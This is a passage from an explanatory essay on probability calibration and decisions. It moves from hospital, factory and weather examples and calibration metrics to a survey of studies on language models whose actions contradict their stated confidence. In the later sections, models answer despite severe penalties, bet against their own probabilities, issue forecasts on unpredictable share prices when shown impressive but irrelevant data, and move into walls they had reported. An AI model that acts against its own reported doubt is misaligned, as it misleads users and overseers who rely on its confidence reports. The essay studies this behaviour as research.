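| 40% for 200, 2.5% for 800 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 360 |
| Certain and correct | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Using the first system leads to more than twice the loss of using the second, yet the doctor who uses it has no swap regret. A doctor who sees 10% for everyone could only switch to treating everyone, which would lead to a loss of 1,000. Zero swap regret means that the doctor made the best use of the forecasts, even if they contained little information.

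A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about what will happen. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes another result by Foster and Vohra, in which an adversary chooses each day's weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. A forecaster who always follows a predictable rule fails, because the adversary can choose a dry day whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and a wet one otherwise. But a forecaster who partly randomizes can become calibrated in the long run, even if past weather contains no information about tomorrow's.

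Subramani and colleagues show that expected calibration error (ECE) can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a language model is right half the time. One confidence estimator gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. Another gives 50% to every answer. The first separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25. The second does not distinguish them at all, yet it scores better, with an ECE of zero.

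They also found a milder form of this in practice. They tested six language models on tool-calling, which requires a model to select a software function and supply its inputs. Two baseline confidence estimators had an average calibration error of 0.02, while an estimator trained on the models' internal activity had an error of 0.06. But the less calibrated estimator was more useful for deciding which outputs to trust. Averaged over all possible thresholds, it scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for the baselines.

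The Brier score, which also rewards separation, correctly ranks the two-group hospital system (0.0675) above the constant forecast of 10% (0.09). However, *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that choosing the system with the best Brier score can still lead to worse decisions. In its example, half of 100 days are rainy. One forecaster says 50% every day and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another always says 0% or 100%, is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days, and has a better score of 0.20.

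Each day, a gambler must bet on rain or on no rain. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet on no rain wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Betting on rain is better whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Using the first forecaster's predictions, the gambler always bets on rain and wins 40 over the 100 days. Using the second forecaster's, the gambler bets against rain whenever the forecast is 0%, is wrong on a fifth of those days, and wins 30 overall.

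The second forecaster is overconfident. Recalibration would change its "0%" to 20% and its "100%" to 80%. Both are above 10%, so the gambler would bet on rain every day and win 40 again. Poorly calibrated forecasts can therefore mislead even when they separate rainy days from dry ones well, and calibrated forecasts can be useless if they don't separate them.

No other single score solves the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, a forecaster can score as well as a constant forecast and still leave some user worse off than the constant forecast would. Their proof helps explain why by treating any such rule as a weighted mixture of users with different thresholds for acting. The Brier score gives all these thresholds equal weight. Only a few thresholds matter to a hospital, and forecasts can improve on average while getting worse at those.

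### Averages that hide groups

The cancelling errors that Lane described can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose another system gives every patient a 60% risk, but medical history makes the real risk 90% for half of them and 30% for the other half. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is off by 30 percentage points for every patient.

The threshold determines which patients are harmed. If treatment costs 4 and an untreated illness costs 8, the threshold is 50%, so the doctor treats everyone. Of every 100 patients, 35 healthy people in the low-risk group are treated only because the system combines the two groups. If treatment costs 6, the threshold is 75%, so the doctor treats nobody and 45 ill patients in the high-risk group go untreated. A doctor who knew the group risks would treat only the high-risk half in both cases, reducing the total cost from 400 to 320 in the first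 and from 480 to 420 in the second.

Calibration only guarantees that a forecast is right on average over everyone who receives it, so two calibrated systems can give the same person different probabilities. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain for the same day because they group days differently. A low-risk patient could likewise get 60% from one calibrated system and 30% from another. Each figure would be right on average for the group in which that system placed the patient.

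The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. In this example, the system would have to display 90% and 30%. Gopalan and Hu explain that if the collection of groups is rich enough, multicalibration also ensures that the forecasts are useful, so it helps with uninformative forecasts too.

But developers must choose the groups, and each group needs enough data. Checking that a forecast of 60% is right to within five percentage points requires about 370 patients who belong to the group and have that forecast. For a rare disease, a decade of records may not include that many. Every patient also belongs to groups that nobody thought to list, so multicalibration reduces the problem but does not guarantee an accurate probability for each individual.

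### Rare disasters

The forecasts in both examples were perfectly calibrated. Real forecasts are only approximately calibrated, and when the stakes are very high, an error too small to measure can change the decision.

Imagine a system that decides whether a factory can skip a safety inspection. Skipping it saves 1, unless a fault then causes an accident, which costs 10,000. The system estimates the chance of an accident at 0.00005, but the real chance is 0.001. The expected results of skipping an inspection are:

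According to the forecast: 0.99995 × 1 − 0.00005 × 10,000 ≈ +0.5

In reality: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −9

The break-even probability is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.0001, which lies between the forecast and the true probability. The system therefore recommends skipping every inspection, and each recommendation loses about 9 on average. Its ECE is 0.00095, which would be excellent on any benchmark. The forecast error adds less than a millionth to the expected Brier score.

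The factory could take a long time to discover the mistake. If it skips 1,000 inspections, there is a 37% chance that no accident happens. Engineers would need about 30,000 skipped inspections without an accident to be 95% confident that the real probability of an accident was below the break-even point. If the forecast were wrong, that many skipped inspections would cause about 30 accidents.

One response is to consider how bad failures are as well as how often they happen. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, distinguishes two measures of risk. Value-at-risk at the 1% level is the highest result that an action meets or exceeds in at least 99% of cases. For skipping an inspection it is +1, because accidents happen in far fewer than 1% of cases, and it would still be +1 if the loss from an accident were a billion. Conditional value-at-risk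 is the average result in the worst 1% of cases. At the real accident rate, a tenth of those cases are accidents, so the average for skipping an inspection is about −999.

Even with the mistaken forecast of 0.00005, the conditional value-at-risk of skipping the inspection is about −49. A factory that required this figure to be at least zero, the value of inspecting, would inspect, so this more cautious rule would protect it from the system's error. If the forecast were correct, however, the factory would give up a gain of 0.5 each time. The rule also works only if the accident is listed as a possible outcome.

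### Costs and changed conditions

The doctor's threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the harm of leaving the illness untreated, and a forecast includes neither. Suppose treatment does 1 unit of harm and the forecast is 10% for everyone. If an untreated illness does 8 units of harm, the threshold is 12.5% and the doctor treats nobody. If it does 20, the threshold falls to 5% and the doctor treats everyone. These harms also differ between patients. Treatment might do 5 units of harm to someone who reacts badly to the drug. If the untreated illness does 8, that patient's threshold is 62.5%, so a forecast of 40% no longer justifies treatment.

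Calibrated forecasts let people who weigh errors differently use the same probability, each with their own threshold for acting. A vendor who replaces the probability with a single "treat" or "don't treat" label takes away their choice of threshold. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) advises users in high-stakes settings to record the losses they attach to each possible state, and stresses that measuring uncertainty "does not authorise delegation of the underlying decision."

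The guarantee also applies only when the patients come from the population on which the forecasts were calibrated. Suppose the hospital lends its two-group system to a clinic in the middle of an outbreak. The system still displays 2.5% for 800 patients, but 15% of them are now ill. The doctor leaves all 800 untreated, as before. The loss from that decision rises from 160 to 960, whereas treating them all would have resulted in a loss of 800.

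Simeone distinguishes two ways conditions can change. In an outbreak, the illness becomes more common. A new scanner produces different images, though the illness is as common as before. In both cases, the decision maker can set a limit on how far conditions might change and choose the action with the best worst-case result within it. If the doctor allows for an error of 12 percentage points, a forecast of 2.5% could mean a true risk as high as 14.5%, so the doctor treats everyone. This saves 160 in the outbreak but wastes 640 in normal times, and the doctor cannot learn from the calibration data how large an error to allow for.

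### How much a calibration error can cost

Despite these gaps, calibration error matters for decisions, because researchers have proved how much harm a given error can do.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied forecasts made without knowing who will use them. Their measure, U-calibration error, is the most that any user whose payoffs lie within fixed limits would have gained by assuming the overall average every time instead of following the forecasts. If the error is low, no such user would have done much better with the average.

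Zero U-calibration error is a modest standard. Suppose a forecaster says 25% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always rains. Every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But some users could do much better by reading 25% as 0% and 75% as 100%.

Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), which Hu and Wu introduced, counts this loss. It is the largest swap regret of any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it is zero only for perfect calibration. Hu and Wu relate it to ECE by the inequalities

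ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

To derive the upper limit, suppose the forecast is p but the real frequency is q. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so changing the probability from p to q changes the expected payoff of any action by at most |p − q|. The action that looked best at p can therefore lose up to |p − q|, and another action can gain up to |p − q|. Since the other action was no better at p, it is better by at most 2|p − q| at q. Averaging over all forecasts gives 2 × ECE. The lower limit comes from the person who announces a number and is scored by squared error. Their regret is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is at least ECE².

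Both extremes can occur. If a forecaster always says 50% and it rains 55% of the time, the ECE is 0.05. Someone who earns 1 for a correct guess could treat the forecast as a tie and always guess "dry". They would be right on 45% of days instead of 55% and lose an average of 0.10 a day, which is twice the ECE. But if the forecasts are spread evenly over nearly the whole range and each is five points too high, the ECE is again 0.05 while the CDL is about 0.0025. The CDL is so small because, for any one user, few forecasts are close enough to the threshold for the error to change the decision, and a wrong decision near the threshold loses little.

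In another example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 40% when the real frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of that threshold. Someone with a threshold of 30% does lose, because they carry an umbrella on days when the chance of rain is 20%.

Critics therefore overstate their case when they treat ECE as irrelevant to decisions. ECE does stay the same however risky the task is, which Subramani and colleagues count as a drawback, but the bound holds at every level of risk, and a user only has to multiply it by the range of the payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that calibration error "lacks a decision-theoretic foundation", but their own paper helps provide one by proving that a user with payoffs between −1 and 1 loses at most four times the calibration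 error relative to the best constant forecast.

For the doctor, whose costs range from 0 to 8, an ECE of 0.01 can cause an average loss of at most 0.16 per patient, or 160 per 1,000 patients. This guarantee is useful, but the loss it allows is much smaller than the difference of 440 between the two perfectly calibrated systems, so the hospital would probably gain more from better separation than from better calibration. The factory's costs have a range of 10,001, so an ECE of 0.00095 permits a loss of up to 19 per inspection. The actual loss of 9 is within the bound, but the stakes are so high that the bound still allows large losses.

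The bound also requires a stricter version of ECE, which compares each exact forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Most benchmarks report a version that groups forecasts before making the comparison.

### Measures that people can test and use

The stricter ECE is hard to measure because a modern system rarely gives exactly the same forecast twice, so most of its forecasts have only one outcome to compare with. Kleinberg and colleagues show how sensitive this makes the ECE to small changes in the forecasts. They start with a constant forecast of 50%, which has no calibration error if it rains on half the days. They then move each forecast by a different amount, at most 0.001, towards what happened. No user does any worse, but each forecast is now unique and the ECE jumps from zero to about 0.5.

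Smooth calibration error avoids such jumps by combining the errors of neighbouring forecasts, but it can stay low even when small differences between forecasts lead to bad decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who says 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. The smooth error is only about 0.0001, because the forecasts are close to a constant 50%, which would be calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one.

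Hartline and colleagues address this problem by adding a little random noise to each forecast before anyone uses it. In the example, the noise would put the forecast above or below 50% almost at random, so the user would be right about half the time, as with a constant 50%. If the forecasts are a distance ε from calibration, noise reduces both ECE and CDL to around √ε. No method that works from such forecasts alone can do fundamentally better. Because of the square root, even an ε of 0.0001 allows an error of roughly 0.01.

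*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) names two requirements for a calibration measure. A measure is testable if people can estimate it from a realistic amount of data, and actionable if a low value limits the losses of people who use the forecasts. Expected calibration error (ECE) is actionable but often not testable, while the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster is testable but not actionable. The paper proposes cutoff calibration error, which checks calibration over whole intervals of forecasts, such as everything from 20% to 35%. This measure is testable, and it limits how much users lose by not reinterpreting the forecasts, as long as they consider only reinterpretations that never reverse the order of any two forecasts.

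Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because no measure can both limit the regret of everyone who acts on exact forecasts and approach zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In any sample, every forecast is different, so with hindsight someone could reinterpret each one as 0 or 1 to match what happened. For a person whose loss is the squared error, the apparent regret is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is.

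Gopalan and colleagues showed that testing is possible when the allowed reinterpretations preserve the order of the forecasts, and for some less regular kinds too. It is not possible when every smooth reinterpretation is allowed, although restricting them to smooth ones had solved the problem for other measures. The researchers also showed that isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts forecasts without changing their order, does nearly as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for every user at once. A hospital can therefore recalibrate its forecasts this way before it knows who will use them or how those users weigh different errors.

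Bairaktari and colleagues restrict the user's behaviour instead. The user rounds each forecast to a coarser grid, say to the nearest few per cent, and then takes the best action for the rounded number. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, sets the coarseness of the grid by balancing rounding error against calibration error. A user who rounds in the matching way has a swap regret of at most four times the measure, with no limit on how they might reinterpret the forecasts afterwards. Quadrupling the sample halves the error in estimating the measure, ignoring a slowly growing factor, whereas an ECE based on ordinary grouping needs about eight times the sample for the same improvement.

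In experiments, soft-binned CDL tracked swap regret in every kind of case tested, while the cutoff measure stopped tracking it when the best reinterpretation changed the order of the forecasts. This is good evidence for using soft-binned CDL to detect miscalibration. But like ECE and CDL, it is zero for a system that displays 10% for everyone, so a hospital should never choose a system by this measure alone.

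### Matching the measure to the decision

Simeone's lecture notes start with what the decision maker wants and knows, then derive the form of uncertainty that is enough to make the best decision.

| Situation | Form of uncertainty | How to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The real probabilities are known and the average result matters | The probability of each outcome | Best expected result |
| The real probabilities are known and the result must hold in, say, 95% of cases | A set of outcomes with a 95% chance of including the true one | Best worst case within the set |
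| Someone else supplies a fixed forecasting system | A calibrated forecast | Best expected result, taking the forecast at face value |
| There are limited data and no assumed model | A credal set around the observed frequencies | Best expected result under the worst distribution in the set |
| There are limited data and an assumed model | Probabilities for the model's possible parameters | Best expected result, averaged over the parameters |

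The first two rows can lead to different treatment for the same patient. If the chance of illness is known to be 10%, a doctor who wants to minimize average cost does not treat, because that is below the 12.5% threshold. A doctor who wants a guarantee that holds in 95% of cases needs a set of outcomes that is at least 95% likely to include the truth. "Healthy" alone is only 90% likely, so the set must also include "ill". The worst-case cost is then 8 without treatment and 1 with it, so this doctor treats. If the chance of illness is 2.5%, "healthy" alone is enough, and neither doctor treats.

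The fourth row addresses a problem that Simeone calls out-of-sample disappointment. A decision maker who treats observed frequencies as exact will find that the real result is worse than the estimate about half the time. A credal set that is wide enough to include the real probabilities with 95% confidence reduces this to at most 5%. For two outcomes and n past cases, one sufficient width on each side of the observed frequency is

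√((2 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

Suppose the hospital's forecasts are frequencies among past patients. For the 200 patients at 40%, the range is about 30% to 50%, all above the 12.5% threshold. For the 800 at 2.5%, it is 0 to about 8%, all below the threshold. Sampling error therefore does not change either decision, and the doctor would make the same decisions under a cautious rule as under an average one. For the system that displays 10% for everyone, the range is about 5% to 15%, which includes the threshold. A doctor using the cautious rule would treat all 1,000 patients and one using the average rule would treat none, even though this forecast is based on more data than either of the others.

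## When language models report doubt and act against it

A doctor who reads a forecast decides separately what to do about it, but a language model working as an agent makes both the forecast and the decision. Its honest forecast therefore protects people only if it acts accordingly. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) call the difference between what a model does and what its stated confidence implies the action-belief gap. For example, a model has this gap if it reports 60% confidence in a drug dose but gives the dose anyway when a mistake could kill the patient.

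### Raising the cost of a mistake

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval to see whether models become more careful as the penalty for mistakes rises. Like Kalai and colleagues' exam rule, it gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducts λ points for a wrong answer. In RiskEval, λ goes as high as 100. The model is given the penalty and must state its confidence. At λ = 100, it should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

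Ten models released in 2025 were tested on three benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is correct because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

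The table shows scores for six of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided each score by 1 + λ to keep it between −1 and 1. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the optimal threshold, λ/(1 + λ), to the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score from the optimal rule |
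|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 0.73 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | 0.47 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 0.82 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 88% | 0.85 | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |

The optimal rule helped every model, so the stated confidence contained information that the models had not used in their decisions. But that information was poor, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85 across the ten models. Even with the rule, all ten scored below zero, the score a program would get by abstaining from every question.

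A model following the rule answers only when the expected gain is positive, so its expected score could not fall below zero if its confidence were calibrated. Any remaining loss must come from bad confidence estimates. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 0.775, of which following the rule would have recovered 0.313, and overconfidence accounts for the other 0.462. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss came from acting against its stated doubt. Wang and colleagues conclude that models "know" they might be wrong but fail to act on it, which describes GPT-5-nano much better than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

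GPQA gives clearer evidence of a gap between reported confidence and action, because four models were reasonably calibrated there, with an ECE below 0.1 at the high penalties. Their own decisions still scored between −0.06 and −0.27. The rule raised all four scores to zero or slightly above, mostly by making the models abstain. On GSM8K the rule made little difference. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because that model was underconfident, so the rule discarded correct answers.

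The wording of the test may have encouraged answering, because the instructions asked the model to "provide your best answer" even though they also said that abstaining earned nothing. Wang and colleagues tried a second version that told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low. The results barely changed, but this version still asked for a best answer. The HLE and GSM8K results also rest on only 128 questions for each penalty.

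### Bets, searches and impressive data

Exam rules are artificial, so Pal and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on decisions closer to an agent's work. They first checked that the models could act on a probability at all. A model has $100, and a market puts the chance of heads on a fair coin at 25%. A $100 bet on heads pays $400 half the time, or $200 on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings should bet everything on heads. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash bet the full $100 on heads.

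The researchers then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model for its probability, and in a separate prompt showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

Sensibly learning from the market price does not explain the result. A model that estimates a 70% chance and is given a market price of 50% might lower its estimate to 60% and bet less, but it would still have no reason to bet on "no". The bets were not random either, since the models mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal from average winnings to a more cautious one.

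In another test, Pal and colleagues let models either answer a trivia question or call a search tool that was guaranteed to be right, and told them to search only if unsure. They did not define a correct confidence threshold for searching, and checked only whether models searched more often when less confident. Most did to a moderate degree, but some combinations of model and confidence measure showed no relationship.

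In the last test, the model was told that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should change its answer more often when it doubts that answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Averaged over the tests, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the result does not support the hope that calibrating a model will also make it act on its doubts.

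In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) studied newer models under a different kind of pressure. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played an analyst whose client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Over such a short period, the answer is close to a coin toss. The model could give a probability, search for information available up to that day, or decline because nobody can know.

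The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a professional-looking panel of technical indicators. Their stated probabilities barely changed, with the average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Aggarwal counts every answer as a commitment, even a forecast of 52%, which is close to a coin toss. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the share of commitments with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a panel makes models issue forecasts, but not that it makes them issue bold ones. A person may ignore a forecast of 52%, but a program that trades whenever it receives an answer will trade on noise. The forecasts were also slightly less accurate than always answering 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25.

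Using figures from the wrong date made little difference to how often models answered. In a follow-up with 24 events, they answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full one and 36.8% with a full one in which every figure came from the wrong date. A panel for the wrong company did reduce answers, to 3.5% in the original test. The models could also read the panels, since they were 99.9% accurate on questions that the data settled, such as whether an indicator was above a given value.

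These averages hide large differences between models. When shown the most data on unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, GPT-5.4 answered every time, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered. The weather results are the weakest evidence because the panel included a rain forecast that may have had some value. No study of the gap described here tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and because the range is so wide, the average is not a reliable guide to how those models behave.

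### Evidence that confidence does guide abstention

A Google DeepMind study provides evidence against this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested in four phases whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain.

1. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.
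2. It saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these choices far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.
3. The researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it chose. They added a pattern that distinguished questions it was confident about from questions it was not. Pushing towards low confidence produced abstention on 66.5% of questions, and pushing towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%.
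4. They told the models to abstain below a given confidence and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose.

The third phase is the most important because a correlation alone could arise if hard questions caused both low confidence and abstention. However, the researchers found the pattern by comparing questions on the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The pattern may therefore include a direct inclination to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, but that shift is nearly the same as the decision to answer.

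The researchers also had to find conditions under which models would abstain. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Gemma barely responded to the original threshold instruction, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. The study therefore shows that confidence can control abstention under suitable conditions, but not that it usually does.

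GPT-4o's decisions were also far from ideal. It declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It was more cautious than its instructions called for. With an instructed threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer on questions where its confidence was 80%.

### How both findings can hold

A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 77%, whatever the stakes, would decline the questions it doubts most, as Kumaran and colleagues found. It would also decline the same questions when the penalty for a mistake rises from 1 to 100, as Wang and colleagues found, although its threshold should rise from 50% to 99%. A threshold of 77% is right only for a penalty of about 3.3. Using confidence to decide whether to answer and adjusting to the stakes are separate abilities.

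That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o did respond to the thresholds it was given. But the two studies gave different instructions. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to estimate its confidence before choosing. RiskEval stated a penalty, which the model had to convert into a threshold itself. Kumaran and colleagues also listed abstaining as a permitted reply, while RiskEval asked for a best answer.

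*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated some of these influences using 12 versions of small open models. The instructions told a model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although it should have increased.

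Without the line, raising the threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. A model's decisions at different thresholds contradicted one another on up to 40% of questions. For example, it might decline a question when the instructions required 50% confidence but answer it when they required 90%, and no fixed level of confidence in the answer can justify both choices.

The 91% mostly reflects these models' response to being offered a way to abstain, so it doesn't show that they were careful about mistakes. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

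### Is the fault in the action or in the report?

A gap between report and action could mean that the model acts badly on what it believes, or that it acts on something else and its report is wrong. Pal and colleagues think both are likely. Their results varied with how they measured confidence, which suggests that none of the measures captures a single belief behind all of a model's actions.

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test a model's reported uncertainty without knowing its preferences. They gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and of children brought to a doctor with fever or crying. Each model gave the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

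Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom are ill. If the 30% reflects all its information about each patient, its decisions cannot distinguish the ill from the healthy. If it diagnoses half of the ill patients and only a tenth of the healthy ones, its decisions must depend on information that the 30% leaves out. The difference can't come from how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms, because a rational agent with the same weighting would treat all 200 patients alike, apart from random variation.

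All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, so the stated probabilities could not have been the full beliefs of a rational agent. Knowing a patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by 23% in the worst failure, but by less than 1% in several others.

Some of the failure may be noise. A model's stated probability for the same patient typically varied by about 10 percentage points when the researchers repeated the question. If the model happened to estimate 25% when asked for a number and 45% when making a decision, the decision would seem to reflect information that the stated probability left out.

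A further test measured whether a model becomes more likely to diagnose a condition as the probability it states rises. For the choice between diagnosing and ruling out, 15 of the 16 combinations showed no significant violation. Most of the violations involved deferring, and GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning had none. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the departures from rationality are often mild, and that stated probabilities can be useful once someone has checked them for the model and task. Passing the tests would not prove that a model is rational, since a program that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first one.

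Kumaran and colleagues also found signs that what models report about their confidence is incomplete. Models' verbal ratings of their own answers correlated only weakly (about 0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence taken from the answer probabilities, and each measure helped predict abstention when the other was known. In Gemma, both appeared to be partial readings of a richer internal signal. *RiskEval*-style rules that act on the stated number alone may therefore discard information the model could have used.

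Yet a model's decision to answer or abstain is not always a better guide to the truth than its reported confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how often models abstained on questions they had earlier got right and wrong. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the factual questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. Qwen 3 235B abstained on 13% and 7% respectively, so it answered most of the questions it had got wrong.

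Other experiments show that the fault lies in the decision. Moon gave the small models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model should give an answer that is 70% likely to be right when the threshold is 50%, and abstain when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. A bad confidence report cannot explain this, because Moon supplied the probability. GPT-4o's perfect bets on the coin suggest that larger models can act on a probability they are given, even when they do not act on their own estimates.

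Aggarwal's models could also judge whether a question was knowable, but they did not use that judgment by default. When told to classify each question as knowable or not before acting, they labelled 90% of the full-panel questions unpredictable. Across questions with and without a panel, they answered only 0.4% of those they had labelled this way. The share of full-panel questions they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%, so the effect came from making the judgment and not just from having more instructions to read.

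In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two faults separately inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, collecting a key to open a door. They estimated its beliefs about the maze from its internal activity, and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. They then divided the expected loss from each move into the part caused by not choosing the best move given the model's beliefs and the part caused by its uncertainty about its situation.

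| | Expected loss | Loss from not acting on beliefs | Loss from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before written reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| After written reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |

Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, although the beliefs became less precise. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway.

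The division depends on knowing what the model values, but the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also found that information they could read in the model's activity did not necessarily control its behaviour. Giving the model reasoning text from a different decision redirected its move, while editing its internal activity had little effect.

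An action can also fit a stated belief and still be a mistake. In Joshi (2026), *Confident at the moment of action*, language models played a form of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. Every turn, the model stated how likely each enemy piece was to be the royal one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given a more than 50% chance of being royal. If it had been calibrated, more than 31 of them would have been royal, but only one was.

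Part of the reason is that a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the royal one, and the model evidently did not account for this. The other models that Joshi tested made at most 24 such captures each, too few to rank them. A supervisor who let an agent act whenever its stated confidence was above 50% would have approved all 62 of this model's captures. The mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs, so closing the action-belief gap would not have prevented them.

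### Training the decision

If a model can judge its own uncertainty but doesn't act on that judgment, training might connect the two. Aggarwal trained a small three-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included an impressive but irrelevant panel of data, and these were matched with cases in which the panel did settle the question. The model therefore had to learn to tell whether the data answered the question, because declining whenever it saw a panel would fail on the matched cases.

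On the 40 original share-price cases, the trained model never answered an unpredictable question, at any level of data, and it still answered every question that the data could settle. With only 40 cases, its true rate of answering unpredictable questions could be as high as 9%, still far below the leading models' rate of 54.0%.

A simpler explanation would be that the model had learned to decline any question about the future. To test this, Aggarwal asked it about future events it could work out, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and about hidden facts in the present, such as the result of a die already rolled and covered. The model answered 96% of the questions about future events and declined all of those about hidden facts, the opposite of what a rule to decline questions about the future would produce.

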